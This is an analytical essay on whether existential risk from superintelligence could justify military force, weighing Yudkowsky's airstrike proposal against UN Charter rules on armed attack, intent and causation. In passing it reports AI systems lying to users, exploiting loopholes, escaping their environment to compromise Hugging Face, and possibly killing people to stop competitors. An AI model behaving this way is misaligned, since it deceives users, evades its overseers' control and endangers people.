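# Existential Threat from Superintelligence as a Justification for Force

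## The danger claimed and the law on force

Some people who expect artificial intelligence to kill everyone also think that governments should be ready to stop it by force. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the best-known statement of this view in a 2023 TIME article. He asked governments to be willing to destroy by airstrike any data center that trained powerful AI in defiance of an international ban. MIRI's 2025 draft treaty also provides for measures up to military strikes. International law forbids one state from bombing another in nearly all cases, and most moral traditions permit war only on narrow grounds. Whether the risk of extinction fits any of those grounds depends partly on the nature of the claimed danger and partly on what the rules require.

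Superintelligence is an AI system much more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some writers use a stricter definition, such as the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026), who refers in *From Slaves to Synths?* to "entities surpassing human cognition in every domain". The looser definition suits a discussion of force better, since a machine could presumably overpower its makers while remaining worse than people at a few things. No developer has announced such a system, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters for Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that models are "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities".

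### Why a superintelligence might kill everyone

The argument starts from how developers make AI systems. They use an automated training process that adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, the model's weights, instead of writing its behavior line by line. Even the people who train a model mostly cannot interpret its weights. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI paper that contains the draft treaty, conclude that no one can directly set a system's goals. They note that developers still fail at easier problems. Users can talk models past their restrictions, and models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users despite developers' efforts to prevent it.

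Goals that nobody chose are manageable in a weak system but, according to the argument, would be lethal in a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues write that the system might kill people deliberately, to stop them from building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing something to which human survival is irrelevant. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the side-effect version its standard form in a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes. He argued that human bodies contain useful matter, "conveniently located atoms", and that humans depend on many more resources that a machine could put to other uses.

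Humanity might also be unable to learn from accidents with superintelligence, as engineers normally do. The MIRI paper predicts that the hardest problems of control will appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. Warning time could be short if AI systems take over AI research and go from roughly human level to far beyond it in months or a few years.

The last step matters most for the use of force, because extinction would also kill people in countries that never trained a model. One country's caution would therefore do little to protect it. Scher and colleagues guess that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pact between the two powers without global enforcement would probably gain a couple of years. So they call for a halt that covers every country, including those that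 refuse to join. Even so, their enforcement tools include export controls, sanctions and visa bans, with disruption of a project "if needed". The extinction argument by itself supports only the conclusion that nobody should build superintelligence. Concluding that states may bomb those who try requires further premises.

People who work on AI dispute several of these steps. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked researchers how likely it was that at least some leading systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043 (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The median answer was below 50% for only one trait, taking actions to attain power, which is the trait the extinction argument most depends on. The researchers also gave a median chance of only 10% that AI vastly better than humans at every profession would exist within two years of machines matching people at all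 tasks. Those answers predate three years of very fast progress, so they are weak evidence of what the researchers would say today.

Another objection comes from people who share the worry. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and others, describes the risk as many social systems each drifting out of human control. If so, destroying any single building may not end the danger.

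### How far the experts disagree

The 2023 survey is still the usual reference point. Of its 2,778 participants, 1,321 answered a general question about the chance that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5%. Kauk (2026) compares the researchers' answers with those of chatbots in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, and reports a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers running from 0% to 70%. Two other versions of the question went to other participants, and between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the version, put the chance above 10%. All three versions group disempowerment with extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the criticism that a preoccupation with speculative futures distracts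 from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasting, have tended to give much lower estimates. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at a median of 0.38%, while AI experts put it at 3%. A later study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, brought together 22 people who already disagreed about the risk. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptics put it at 0.12%.

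Newer forecasts depend heavily on how fast AI improves. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked its expert panel about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The 10% includes a 1% chance by 2030. Extinction would require far more deaths, so the same experts' estimates for it should be lower, perhaps much lower.

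Individual researchers have meanwhile become blunter. In September 2026, CBS News published *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), reporting the estimate of a senior employee at one of the companies building the technology. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). The following month another safety researcher, Geoffrey Irving, estimated "about a 50% chance we all die" in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yudkowsky's estimate as over 95%. These researchers chose to speak, so their views are weak evidence of what the profession as a whole believes.

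The evidence on AI researchers as a whole is mixed. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 of them. The team's own summary, RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers "our survey suggests not". But that answer rests on an open-ended question about what worries people most, and a researcher who put the chance of extinction at 10% could still name disinformation first. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping the most advanced AI development. In the 2023 survey, 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic and 39% said faster. The questions differ, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

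These estimates can't be reduced to one number because, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes, many experts give no time frame, they define doom differently, and their answers depend on assumptions about how AI will develop and how institutions will respond. The case for force therefore has to be tested, legally and morally, both at a probability of around 0.1% or 1% and at 50% or higher. The probability matters for some tests, such as how much damage a strike may do to avert a catastrophe, but barely matters for others. Whether training a model counts as an attack does not depend on whether the danger is 1% or 95%, and someone could accept Yudkowsky's estimate in full and still find no rule that lets a state act on it.

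### When states may use force

The basic rule is Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, the 1945 treaty that binds all 193 member states. It forbids them to threaten or use force against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence". On the prevailing reading, this covers an airstrike on a single building, even if the attacker doesn't intend to conquer anything. A narrower reading would allow force that isn't aimed at a state's territory or independence. Britain argued a version of this before the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in 1949, after its navy had swept mines in Albanian waters without permission, and the court rejected the argument.

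The ban on force also covers threats. In 1996 the ICJ reasoned that declaring a readiness to use force is unlawful if using that force would be. This matters for proposals to use force over AI, because most of their advocates hope that a credible threat to strike would make the strike unnecessary.

Self-defense is one of two exceptions that states accept to the ban on force. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves this right "if an armed attack occurs", which the International Court of Justice takes to mean only the gravest uses of force. A state may defend itself without permission, but it must report to the Security Council, and its right lasts only until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. Other states may join in if the victim asks them to (collective self-defense). Customary law adds that the force must be necessary, meaning that no peaceful means would stop the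 attack, and proportionate to the task of stopping it. Lawyers disagree about how early a state may use force against an attack that has not yet happened.

The other exception belongs to the UN Security Council. Under Chapter VII of the Charter, the Council can find that a situation is a threat to the peace, impose sanctions and, if those are inadequate, authorize force. It doesn't have to wait for an armed attack. A resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. Most of the leading AI development takes place in the United States and China, and either government could block a resolution to restrain it.

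A government may consent to foreign forces operating on its own territory, and force within the terms of that consent does not breach the ban on force.

Treaties bind the states that join them, and where a treaty conflicts with the Charter, obligations under the Charter prevail. Customary international law comes from what states do and accept as legally required or permitted. It can change, but one state's novel use of force changes little if most others protest. In 1986 the ICJ held that the ban on force exists in custom as well as in the Charter, in a case Nicaragua had brought against the United States over its support for rebels and its mining of Nicaraguan harbors. Most lawyers also regard at least the core of that ban, the prohibition of aggression, as a peremptory norm, which no treaty can set aside.

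The International Court of Justice (ICJ) can clarify the law on force, within limits. It decides disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and its judgments bind only the parties. It also gives UN bodies advisory opinions, which carry weight but aren't binding. The United States rejected the Court's judgment in Nicaragua v. United States and vetoed a Security Council resolution that called on it to comply. So the Court can't stop a government from launching a strike. Judgment on the strike's legality comes afterward, mostly from how other states react, and it influences what later governments think they can do.

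### The conduct of war, and its ethics

The rules described so far are the *jus ad bellum*, the law on when a state may resort to force. A separate body of law, the *jus in bello*, governs how the parties fight and applies equally to all sides, whatever their cause. Attackers may aim only at military objectives and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage they expect. A commercial data center and its engineers are ordinarily civilian. A strike on them could therefore satisfy the *jus ad bellum* and still violate the *jus in bello*.

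Just war ethics, which is separate from the law, is a philosophical tradition about when war is morally right. It runs from medieval theology to Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). Its usual tests include a just cause, last resort, a reasonable prospect of success, and moral proportionality, which weighs the harm a war does against the harm it prevents. After NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 without the Security Council's authorization, an independent commission called the campaign illegal but legitimate. An advocate of strikes on AI projects could likewise concede that the law forbids them and argue that the danger of extinction outweighs the prohibition. Probability matters more in that argument, because a moral weighing can directly count a 10% chance of losing everyone, whereas under the law of self-defense the first question is whether there has been an attack.

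### Three test cases

The danger could arise in quite different ways, and a ground for force that covers one may be useless for another.

In Case A, a state builds superintelligence to dominate its rivals, so there is a government, a hostile purpose and an identifiable set of targets. Rivalry already shapes policy. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that a US Treasury official explained the American refusal to slow down by saying that "the Chinese won't pause".

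In Case B, a private company recklessly builds superintelligence and its government allows it, though neither intends harm. Of the three cases, this is the closest to present conditions, at least as MIRI sees them. Scher and colleagues quote the head of Anthropic putting the chance of a civilization-scale disaster at 10–25%, and they describe the companies as caught in a race that none can leave unilaterally.

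Case C is an escaped system that is already causing mass harm, perhaps from computers in several countries whose governments had no part in making it. Axios reports that OpenAI agents have already escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though that incident fell far short of mass harm. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described the next stage as agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. In Case C, the harm would already be under way, but it would be much less clear which state, if any, had attacked.

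## The 2023 call for airstrikes on rogue data centers and the reactions to it

Yudkowsky's article responded to an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The letter asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky didn't sign because he thought it asked for too little. In TIME on March 29, he wrote that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years.

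Yudkowsky proposed an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs that would bind governments and militaries too. All large clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, would shut down. Governments would cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system, and would lower the cap over the years because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. They would also track every GPU sold and quickly sign agreements to keep the banned work from moving abroad. He considered exempting systems trained only to solve problems in biology, but would drop the exemption if it complicated the ban.

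Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence showed "a country outside the agreement" was building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He said diplomats should state explicitly that preventing extinction by AI matters more than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers would run some risk of such an exchange to make large training runs less likely.

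Under the proposal in this passage, governments would act when a country started building a cluster, before anyone had trained a dangerous system on it and even if that country had never promised not to build one. Yudkowsky later described this as destroying the data center "preemptively", but in legal terms it looks like preventive force, since the danger would still be developing. Unlike the usual attempts by powerful states to keep a weapon for themselves, the rule would at least bind the countries that enforced it. The US military, like North Korea's, would be barred from training a large model.

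### Nuclear strikes and unilateral bombing

Some readers took Yudkowsky to be calling for nuclear strikes on countries that refused to join. He denied this on March 31, in a note that accompanies some copies of the TIME article. He wrote that he had meant that the risk that a nuclear-armed country might retaliate shouldn't prevent a conventional strike. He also supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. His original wording fits that account, and at least one forum critic who had made the accusation withdrew it after rereading the article.

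The correction still leaves a very dangerous policy in place. Yudkowsky wrote that if Britain, the United States and China believed that such clusters might kill everyone, they would not let Russia proceed with one, even if it was certain to answer an airstrike with nuclear weapons. Whether such a strike could ever be proportionate depends heavily on the probabilities. He thought the allies should announce their intention well in advance, even if they were wrong about the danger, because governments have stumbled into wars by misjudging what others would do. He is right that Russia would need to know what the allies would do, whatever their reasons. But a government that thinks its opponents are mistaken may still expect them to back down.

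The nuclear charge did have a basis in an earlier podcast appearance, where Yudkowsky had imagined a treaty under which the United States and China would both use nuclear weapons to enforce a worldwide ban. When a reader quoted the remark to him in 2026, he said that he hadn't remembered making it, and that he had been speaking off the cuff and trying to picture a world that had already survived. He took the remark back and apologized for the phrasing.

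Critics also shortened the proposal to "bombing data centers", which leaves out the ban that the strikes would enforce. On March 30, Yudkowsky objected to people quoting his "call for law and treaty" as a call for violence. He wrote that a treaty governments mean to enforce may require sanctions that starve families or a war that kills people, and that he had stated these harms openly so that opponents could argue they were too great.

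The treaty defense covers only part of the proposal, as he conceded a day later. Treaties bind only the states that join them, and he agreed that an alliance declaring its intent to strike a non-signatory would be "extraordinary". He thought it necessary anyway, since a plan that needed every country's signature would be impossible. The strikes he proposed would be multilateral, but a non-signatory target would not have consented to them.

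Yudkowsky cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq, as a precedent. He said the strike may have kept Iraq from having nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. The precedent is weak because Israel acted alone, the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the strike, and historians dispute whether it slowed Iraq's pursuit of a bomb or led Iraq to pursue one in secret. Yudkowsky didn't expect governments to adopt his plan, which he called a last resort, and wrote that he expected everyone to die.

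### Reactions in 2023

The extinction warning reached the White House within a day. At the press briefing on March 30, a reporter quoted the prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die" and asked press secretary Karine Jean-Pierre whether she agreed that this did not sound good. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* identifies the reporter as Peter Doocy. The White House transcript records laughter. Doocy then asked whether the claim was as crazy as it sounded. Jean-Pierre replied that the government had a "comprehensive process" under way on AI risks, and pointed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the administration had released the previous October. Neither of them mentioned airstrikes, so the exchange does not show what the administration thought about force.

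Much of the detailed criticism came from people in online forums who already took the danger seriously. Some worried mainly about tone. One reader sent the article to four friends outside the field and reported that one thought slowing AI down was sensible, while another wanted safeguards but found the article overwrought. Others objected to the proposal itself. One critic argued that Yudkowsky wanted to attack any country that built AI above a certain level, whether or not it had joined the agreement, and that this was not treaty enforcement. Defenders replied that treaties often ultimately rest on force. Another participant answered that most do not, and that a state that breaks a treaty usually faces sanctions or finds that the other parties stop complying too.

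The critics have the stronger argument on this point. A treaty can specify what happens to a party that breaks its promise, but a country that never joined has not broken one, so the others need a separate justification for bombing it.

Defenders had a better comparison in weapons of mass destruction. One suggested that a state outside the Biological Weapons Convention that openly built biological weapons would expect the parties to respond, perhaps with force. Another pointed to Osirak and to Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected reactor in Syria, neither of which led to war. But in both cases a nuclear-armed state attacked one without nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons, and nobody bombed their programs. North Korea left the treaty in 2003, tested a bomb three years later and faced sanctions. Non-proliferation has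 worked by making nuclear weapons difficult and expensive to get, and it has survived several failures, whereas on Yudkowsky's premises a ban on superintelligence could not survive one. The comparison gives some reason to hope that governments can slow a technology down, but much less reason to think they would go to war with a nuclear power to do so.

In a longer reply, a critic reversed the roles, imagining that China's president, Xi Jinping, declared AI an existential threat and gave the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI or face airstrikes on Silicon Valley. The critic put the chance that Washington would comply below 1%. Washington would suspect a bluff, fear that giving in would invite further demands, and probably speed up its AI research and hide its data centers. The threat would then have raised the risk of nuclear war without making AI safer.

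That example is unfair to Yudkowsky in one respect. His coalition would have shut down its own clusters first, and a threat is harder to dismiss as a power grab when the states making it accept the same restriction. The critic anticipated this and argued that if a nuclear-armed country still refused to join, the coalition would face the same choice between backing down and starting a war. And if most of the world were frightened enough to risk nuclear war, it would also be frightened enough to cut the holdout off from chips and trade, or to spend enormous sums on safety research. This is a strong objection, since neither law nor ethics permits force where peaceful means would work. It is weaker if the holdout already has its chips and is close to finishing a superintelligence.

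The same critic raised the case of a small country, such as Uganda, that has signed no agreement and is bombed for building an AI to find a cure for a disease. Yudkowsky's exemption for biology would protect some such projects, but he had already said he would give it up. The critic also worried that a hostile AI could exploit the policy with fabricated evidence of hidden clusters, much as false claims about weapons of mass destruction preceded the invasion of Iraq.

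### From the article to a draft treaty

The article marked a change for Yudkowsky and for MIRI, which had concentrated on the technical problem of making AI safe. In 2021 he had dismissed the idea that the world would ever coordinate to halt progress in computing. He later said he had turned to policy because nothing else was left. In January 2024 MIRI's new chief executive wrote that policy work offered "a glimmer of hope", and in November 2025 Scher and colleagues turned the idea into treaty language, including an Article XII on Protective Actions. By then Yudkowsky had restated the position in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with MIRI's president, Nate Soares. On the book's website, *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* states that military force by the signatory nations "may be required" if a state is determined to press ahead.

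A different argument for attacking data centers, which does not depend on a ban, appeared in March 2025. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that great powers will sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through AI. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. A state that saw a rival pulling ahead could start with espionage, move on to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, and finally bomb the rival's data centers. It would be protecting itself, because a rival that succeeded could dominate it and a rival that lost control of its system could destroy it. The state could keep building AI itself, and the paper urges the United States to stay competitive, whereas Yudkowsky's coalition would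 have to give the technology up. A state that fears domination can describe its strike as defense against a hostile government, as in Case A, but Yudkowsky's argument applies just as much to a careless company in a friendly country (Case B), where that description doesn't fit.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

During the 2023 arguments, one forum participant predicted that such talk would lead to terrorist attacks on GPU clusters or people who work in AI. In April 2026, many people thought the prediction had come true. Prosecutors allege in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, traveled from Texas to San Francisco to kill the head of an AI company, threw a Molotov cocktail at the executive's home on April 10, and then went to the company's headquarters and tried to break the glass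 doors with a chair. Police found him with kerosene and a document that called for killing AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses.

The executive was Altman, and no one was hurt. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026), the document also referred to humanity's "impending extinction". The charges remain allegations. At a hearing on July 8, a judge set a date for the preliminary hearing, and new details emerged about the accused man's mental health, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

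Supporters of the industry blamed people who warn of extinction. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the "doomers" should look at "what they have helped incite". *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* (Wright, 2026) reports that he also called the attack the logical outcome of the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who criticizes alarm about AI, named Yudkowsky too. She told Goldman (2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*) that apocalyptic language can radicalize anxious young people "even without explicit calls for violence". A Substack essay by Jordan Shatal, which The AI Daily Brief summarized, went further, arguing that the movement had never resolved a contradiction between believing in an existential threat and rejecting extreme action against it.

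The activist groups' dealings with Moreno-Gama don't look like simple incitement. Pause AI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, told Goldman that he had posted 34 messages on its public server in two years and that none explicitly called for violence. Stop AI, a group that favors civil disobedience, said that he had asked on its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, was firmly told that it would, and stopped posting. Days before the attack, someone had fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis council member who supported a local data center, and left a note reading "No data centers". People mostly oppose such projects because of power bills and noise, so fear of extinction can't be the only source of violence over AI.

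Wright argued that people are not morally responsible for violence they neither advocated nor meant to encourage, but that it is still fair to ask whether some kinds of speech make violence more likely. He gave at least as much weight to another cause, the impression that rich opponents of regulation have left no way to bring about change through ordinary politics. His example was OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who had given $50 million to a group that campaigns against AI regulation.

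This dispute mixes two charges. The first is that predictions of extinction drive unstable people to violence. The document police found gives this charge some support, though AI executives have made similar predictions. The second is that Yudkowsky's call for airstrikes gave private attackers permission. The Justice Department's account doesn't mention the airstrike proposal, and nothing else prosecutors have announced connects the accused man to it.

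### Lawful force and private violence

Yudkowsky answered in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He agrees that law rests on force, but says that in a well-run state this force is "predictable and avoidable" and comes from a short list of sources whose rules people can learn. Taxpayers, for example, know that the police will leave them alone if they pay their taxes. Private violence lacks this predictability, and Yudkowsky thinks it is what most people mean by "violence". He wants a law against superintelligence to work the same way as other laws, so that Altman would have only the state to fear, and only if he disobeyed.

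He then argues that private violence would be useless, because only a worldwide ban could work. If someone removed an executive, shareholders would appoint another. If one company collapsed, its researchers would join competitors, and Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, would sell to other customers. Stopping 5% of AI research would not save 5% of humanity, because everyone would still die, slightly later. For the same reason, he writes, people who feared nuclear war after 1945 worked for an international regime instead of attacking the owners of uranium mines.

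Yudkowsky's plan still includes airstrikes. If North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored data center, he would have diplomats say that the United States and China were terrified and would destroy it with conventional weapons unless it closed. He doubts that nuclear retaliation would follow but would accept the risk. He says he used such blunt language in 2023 so that nobody could mistake the threat for diplomatic politeness.

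Readers disputed both halves of the essay. One accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but denied that this distinction matches the one between states and everyone else. The reader argued that the English Parliament, when it took up arms against Charles I, drew its legitimacy from norms the king was violating, and that states can be as capricious as any private attacker. A reader in Russia described laws so broad that everybody breaks them, which lets officials punish whomever they choose. Yudkowsky had limited his claim to states that function well, which protects it from these objections within those states. But a worldwide ban would depend partly on governments that don't function well, and the great powers that enforced it might exempt themselves.

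Another reader asked what should happen "when the Law refuses to act". That is close to the present situation in the United States, where the government has declined to slow AI down. Yudkowsky answers that private violence would still fail. That doesn't settle whether terrorism would be acceptable if it worked, and some readers asked him this. He replied that he had not said it would be, and pointed them to an older essay in which he argued that, among humans, the ends don't justify the means. The 2026 essay itself mostly argues that violence would be futile, so its case is only as strong as its factual claims.

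Those claims are somewhat exaggerated but hold up fairly well. One reader, defending local and lawful efforts, objected that closing even one leading laboratory might gain months for legislation or research. An attacker could reason the same way. But Scher and colleagues guess that even a pause by the whole United States would gain only months. If so, an attack on one company could gain very little. Violence would also drive away the political allies that a treaty needs.

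Yudkowsky also says that, statistically, nonviolent movements succeed more often. Readers asked for evidence, and the best that one of them offered was a 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues of laboratory experiments in which people read news reports about protests. Nonviolent protest raised sympathy for the cause by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while violent protest had no clear effect (an estimate of −0.04, with a 95% interval from −0.19 to 0.12). These results favor nonviolence, but they measure readers' sympathy, not whether protests succeed in changing the law.

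The distinction between lawful and private force is a sound answer to the incitement charge. Calling for a law that governments would enforce is different from calling for individuals to throw firebombs, and people who support police or armies routinely make the same distinction. It is a much weaker defense of strikes on countries outside the agreement. Advance warning can make a threat predictable and avoidable without making it lawful, as in a protection racket, where shopkeepers know what they must pay to avoid harm. Domestic force counts as lawful because some accepted authority made the rule and courts can check how officials apply it. In the North Korean example, the United States and China would make the rule, judge the breach and carry out the punishment. Because the ban on force also covers threats, a clear warning could itself be a violation.

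Whether a strike is avoidable also depends on who has to avoid it. The North Korean government could close its data center, but the technicians inside couldn't, and neither could people in Seoul who might die in the retaliation. In Case B a government could usually avoid the strike by shutting the company down. In Case C the governments whose territory the escaped system had reached might be unable to remove it even if they were warned.

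Legal authority for Yudkowsky's proposal would have to come from the target's consent, the Security Council or an existing right to use force. Few international lawyers seem to have addressed force against AI projects. Just Security's *Artificial Intelligence Archive* includes a September 2026 article by Harold Hongju Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Beatrice Walton on how international lawyers should answer warnings from AI leaders. In an August article, Craig Martin and Michael Kelly presented Canada's AI strategy as a rule-of-law model for governing AI risks. Other articles from those months deal with independent oversight, antitrust and autonomous weapons, and none of the titles mentions attacking a data center. The legal case for or against Yudkowsky's proposal therefore has to draw mostly on older disputes about invasions, nuclear reactors and terrorist groups.

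## Whether building a superintelligence could be an armed attack

Self-defense is the only established right that would let a government bomb an AI project abroad without the host country's consent or the Security Council's approval. Anyone who wants to justify such a strike under existing law therefore has a reason to call the project an attack. Article 51 of the UN Charter requires an armed attack, which is much narrower than what "attack" means in ordinary speech. The ordinary meaning could cover the project, since a person who knowingly does something likely to kill everyone nearby has arguably attacked them.

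However great a danger is, a state has no right of self-defense against it without an armed attack. The International Court of Justice (1986) applied this rule in the case Nicaragua brought against the United States. The United States said it had acted to defend El Salvador, whose rebels it accused Nicaragua of arming. The Court found that Nicaragua had not committed an armed attack, and added that the American measures would have been unlawful even if they had been strictly necessary and proportionate. By the same reasoning, a government could prove that a data center was likely to cause human extinction, and that only bombing would stop it, and still have no right of self-defense. Some lawyers accept force against an attack that is imminent but has not begun, a question the Court left open, but even on their view the imminent event must be an armed attack.

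### Gravity and force

In the same judgment, the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks. A state that sends armed bands across a border commits an armed attack if the "scale and effects" of the operation would have made it one had regular troops carried it out. A "mere frontier incident" is not enough. Giving rebels weapons or supplies is not an armed attack, though it may still be unlawful. The American and British judges dissented, and thought that arming rebels could be part of an armed attack if the state was also involved in other ways.

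The Court was measuring what an operation does, and a training run uses electricity and produces a file of numbers without doing anything violent to anyone. Extinction would exceed any threshold of scale, but when a state builds superintelligence to dominate its rivals (Case A), or a government lets a company build it recklessly (Case B), all of the harm lies in the future and may never come. An escaped system (Case C) would easily meet the threshold once it was killing large numbers of people.

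The Court excluded the supply of weapons as a kind of conduct, without considering how many people the weapons might kill. Its reasoning is therefore relevant here even though, as an advocate of strikes might reply, the Court never considered an activity that could kill eight billion people. The United States had accused Nicaragua of arming people who were already fighting, and building a dangerous machine at home is further from violence than that.

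It is also doubtful that building a machine is a use of force at all. Buchan's *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* (2026) examines how the ban on force applies when a state deploys an AI system that then does damage nobody intended. He takes force to mean violence and identifies it by its effects, which are harm to people or property and, according to a growing number of governments, serious damage to computer systems. A few governments would add economic damage, such as a stock market crash, but Buchan would not.

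Buchan argues that a state doesn't use force merely by sending troops into another country, or by planting software capable of an attack in that country's networks, though either may be an unlawful threat. Some scholars disagree with him about the troops. If he is right about the software, an AI model that is still in its developer's own data center can hardly be a use of force.

This conclusion is hardest to accept in Case A, where the state means to use what it builds. But states may lawfully arm themselves, even when their neighbors are frightened. The United States regarded Nicaragua's military build-up as excessive and as proof of aggressive intent. The International Court of Justice called this irrelevant, because no rule limits a state's armaments except rules the state has accepted. A superintelligence built for conquest would presumably be an armament, so other states would have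 no more right to bomb the project than to bomb a missile factory, unless the builder had signed a treaty against it.

### Intention

Most scholars who have considered the question think a state breaks the ban on force only if it intends to use force against the state it harms, which Buchan calls hostile intent. On this view, a country that fires at an enemy and hits a neutral country by mistake has not used unlawful force against the neutral country. If the builder in Case A lost control and its system killed people everywhere, the test would be met for the rival but not for the rest of the world. In Case B it would not be met for any state, since nobody involved wants to hurt anyone.

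The requirement of hostile intent might still be met, because scholars who impose it also accept that a state intends an effect it knows to be virtually certain, even if it does not want that effect. Yudkowsky's estimate of over 95% comes close to virtual certainty. But intent depends on the beliefs of the state building the superintelligence, not on its accuser's. A government that lets a company continue because it puts the risk at 1%, or even 20%, commits a serious wrong by risking other people's lives, but it does not intend to kill them.

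Buchan himself rejects the requirement of intent. His main evidence is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which happened because the pilots had an outdated map. China called it a blatant transgression of international law "whether deliberate or not", and Russia and Iraq said it had violated the UN Charter. Buchan concedes that none of the three specifically mentioned the ban on force. He also relies on governments' published statements about cyber operations, none of which makes intent a condition. Australia and New Zealand expressly count effects that are "intended or reasonably expected". These statements give his view some support, but not strong support. Governments that don't mention intent may simply be assuming it, since whoever launches a cyber operation has normally already chosen to interfere with someone.

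Even if Buchan is right, he has shown only that an unintended harm can break the ban on force, but self-defense requires an armed attack. In a 2003 case about American strikes on Iranian oil platforms, the Court found no armed attack on the United States, partly because nobody had shown that a mine that damaged an American-flagged ship was laid with the specific intention of harming American ships. Lawyers disagree about whether this created a general requirement of intent. If it did, reckless development of a superintelligence could never be an armed attack, however many people it killed.

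### Causation

If intention is unnecessary, a state's responsibility depends more on causation. For Buchan, causation requires that the harm would not have happened without the state's conduct, and that it was close enough to that conduct for responsibility to be fair. Courts have used several tests of closeness. Buchan prefers to ask whether a reasonable state in the same position would have expected the violent effects.

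He illustrates the test with a surveillance drone that crashes in another country and hurts people there. The state that launched the drone is responsible if a storm was forecast, but not if the storm was a freak event. An AI system that a state has not tested properly is like the drone launched into a forecast storm, since a state that can't predict what its system will do should expect trouble. Buchan extends this to systems that develop an ability to attack which nobody gave them. He wrote that the technology, as far as he understood, had not reached that stage. The intrusion by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face suggests that it is at least much closer.

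The extinction argument fits this test well. Its central premise is that nobody can predict or control what a superintelligence would do, and even the head of Anthropic has warned of disaster. A state that deployed such a system could hardly call the disaster unforeseeable. It is less clear whether a risk of 1% or 0.1% would meet the test. At one point Buchan asks whether a reasonable state would have foreseen that the harm *would* occur in the ordinary course of events, and a 1% risk does not meet that standard. Elsewhere he asks whether it would have foreseen the *potential* for harm, a standard that almost any risk would meet. Because the probability of extinction is so disputed, the answer depends on which standard applies.

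The race between developers also makes causation hard to establish. If several companies are a few months apart and any of them would have released a lethal system, the harm would have happened even if the first company had stopped. Buchan notes that the usual test of causation fails where several causes would each have been enough, and that international courts have shown little sign of adopting the alternative tests that some national legal systems use. A state could in theory escape responsibility by arguing that its competitors would have caused the harm anyway. A court would probably find a way to reject this defense, since every competitor could make it.

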